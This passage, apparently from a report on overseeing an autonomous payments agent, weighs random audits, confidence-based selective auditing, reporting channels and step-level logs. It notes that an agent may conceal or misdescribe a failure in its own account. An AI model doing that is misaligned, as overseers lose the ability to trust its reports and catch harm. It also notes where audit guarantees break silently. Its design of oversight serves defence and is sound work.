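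Changes to tools are easy to miss. A supplier may update its payment software, or a developer may replace a model but keep its name, and the company would keep adding new results to the old record. The company should log the version of every component with each action, and treat tasks that use a changed tool as new until an audit suggests otherwise.

### What a more reliable record costs

The most important safeguard is a random audit at the same rate at every autonomy level. With a constant rate, a change in what auditors find reflects the agent's behaviour and not the amount of checking. Before promotion, the sample should include payments that reviewers rejected as well as those they approved, and auditors should judge each payment as the agent originally proposed it.

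A 5% audit would cover 50 payments a week, or 12.5 hours of work if a thorough check takes 15 minutes. Approving all 1,000 payments at a minute each takes about 17 hours, so the audit would take up three-quarters of the time that promotion saved. It would also be slow to reveal a rise in harm. In half a year, auditors would examine 1,300 payments and find 6 or 7 harmful ones, or 13 if the harm rate had doubled. The audit shows whether the record is accurate, but the company still needs a faster way to detect harm.

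Adding targeted checks to the random ones makes better use of auditors' time. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, propose auditing every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold and spot-checking the rest with a fixed probability, γ. The threshold rises when a spot check finds an error. Each such error counts 1/γ times, to stand for those that nobody checked. The method keeps the share of errors that escape audit near a chosen target:

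**distance from the target ≤ (1/η + 1/γ) ÷ expected number of errors**

Here η sets how far the threshold moves after each error. The guarantee needs no assumption about the quality of the confidence scores, but it is weak when errors are rare. With γ at 5% and η at 0.1, the numerator is 30. The payments agent proposes about 260 harmful payments a year, so the share that escapes could be 12 percentage points from the target. For an agent with a harm rate of 0.1%, it could be 58 points away.

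Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant that suits the payments company better. It limits unaudited harmful payments as a share of all payments, and the margin shrinks to 0.06 percentage points over a year's 52,000 payments. Both versions assume that the auditor is always right and gives a verdict immediately. If an audit missed a forged invoice, the guarantee would break without any sign.

Better confidence scores reduce the amount of human review an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other needed 29.6%. A company choosing an agent should therefore compare how much review each one needs as well as how often it makes errors.

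A separate reporting channel takes fewer resources. A small company could use one form that goes to someone outside the agent's team. Larger organisations would have to match reports of the same incident from several channels to avoid counting some harms twice.

Step-level logs cost little to store, but they can contain customers' data, which creates a privacy risk. In Zhao, Xu and colleagues' tests, a reduced log of risk scores, outcomes, and harm and cost at each step was enough to certify the same limit on harm as the full record, so a company may be able to delete much of the rest. It has to keep the logs for as long as reports keep coming, and for the payments agent, about 1% of reports take more than 18 weeks to arrive. The log should record the commands the agent ran as well as its own account of them, because an agent may conceal or misdescribe a failure.

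More detailed logs do not necessarily make people better at catching errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a clearer display of an agent's assumptions and requirements helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The logs are more useful for tracing a reported harm and testing a proposed gate. If the company can afford only one of the three safeguards, it should choose the random audit, because the other two depend on someone noticing the harm.
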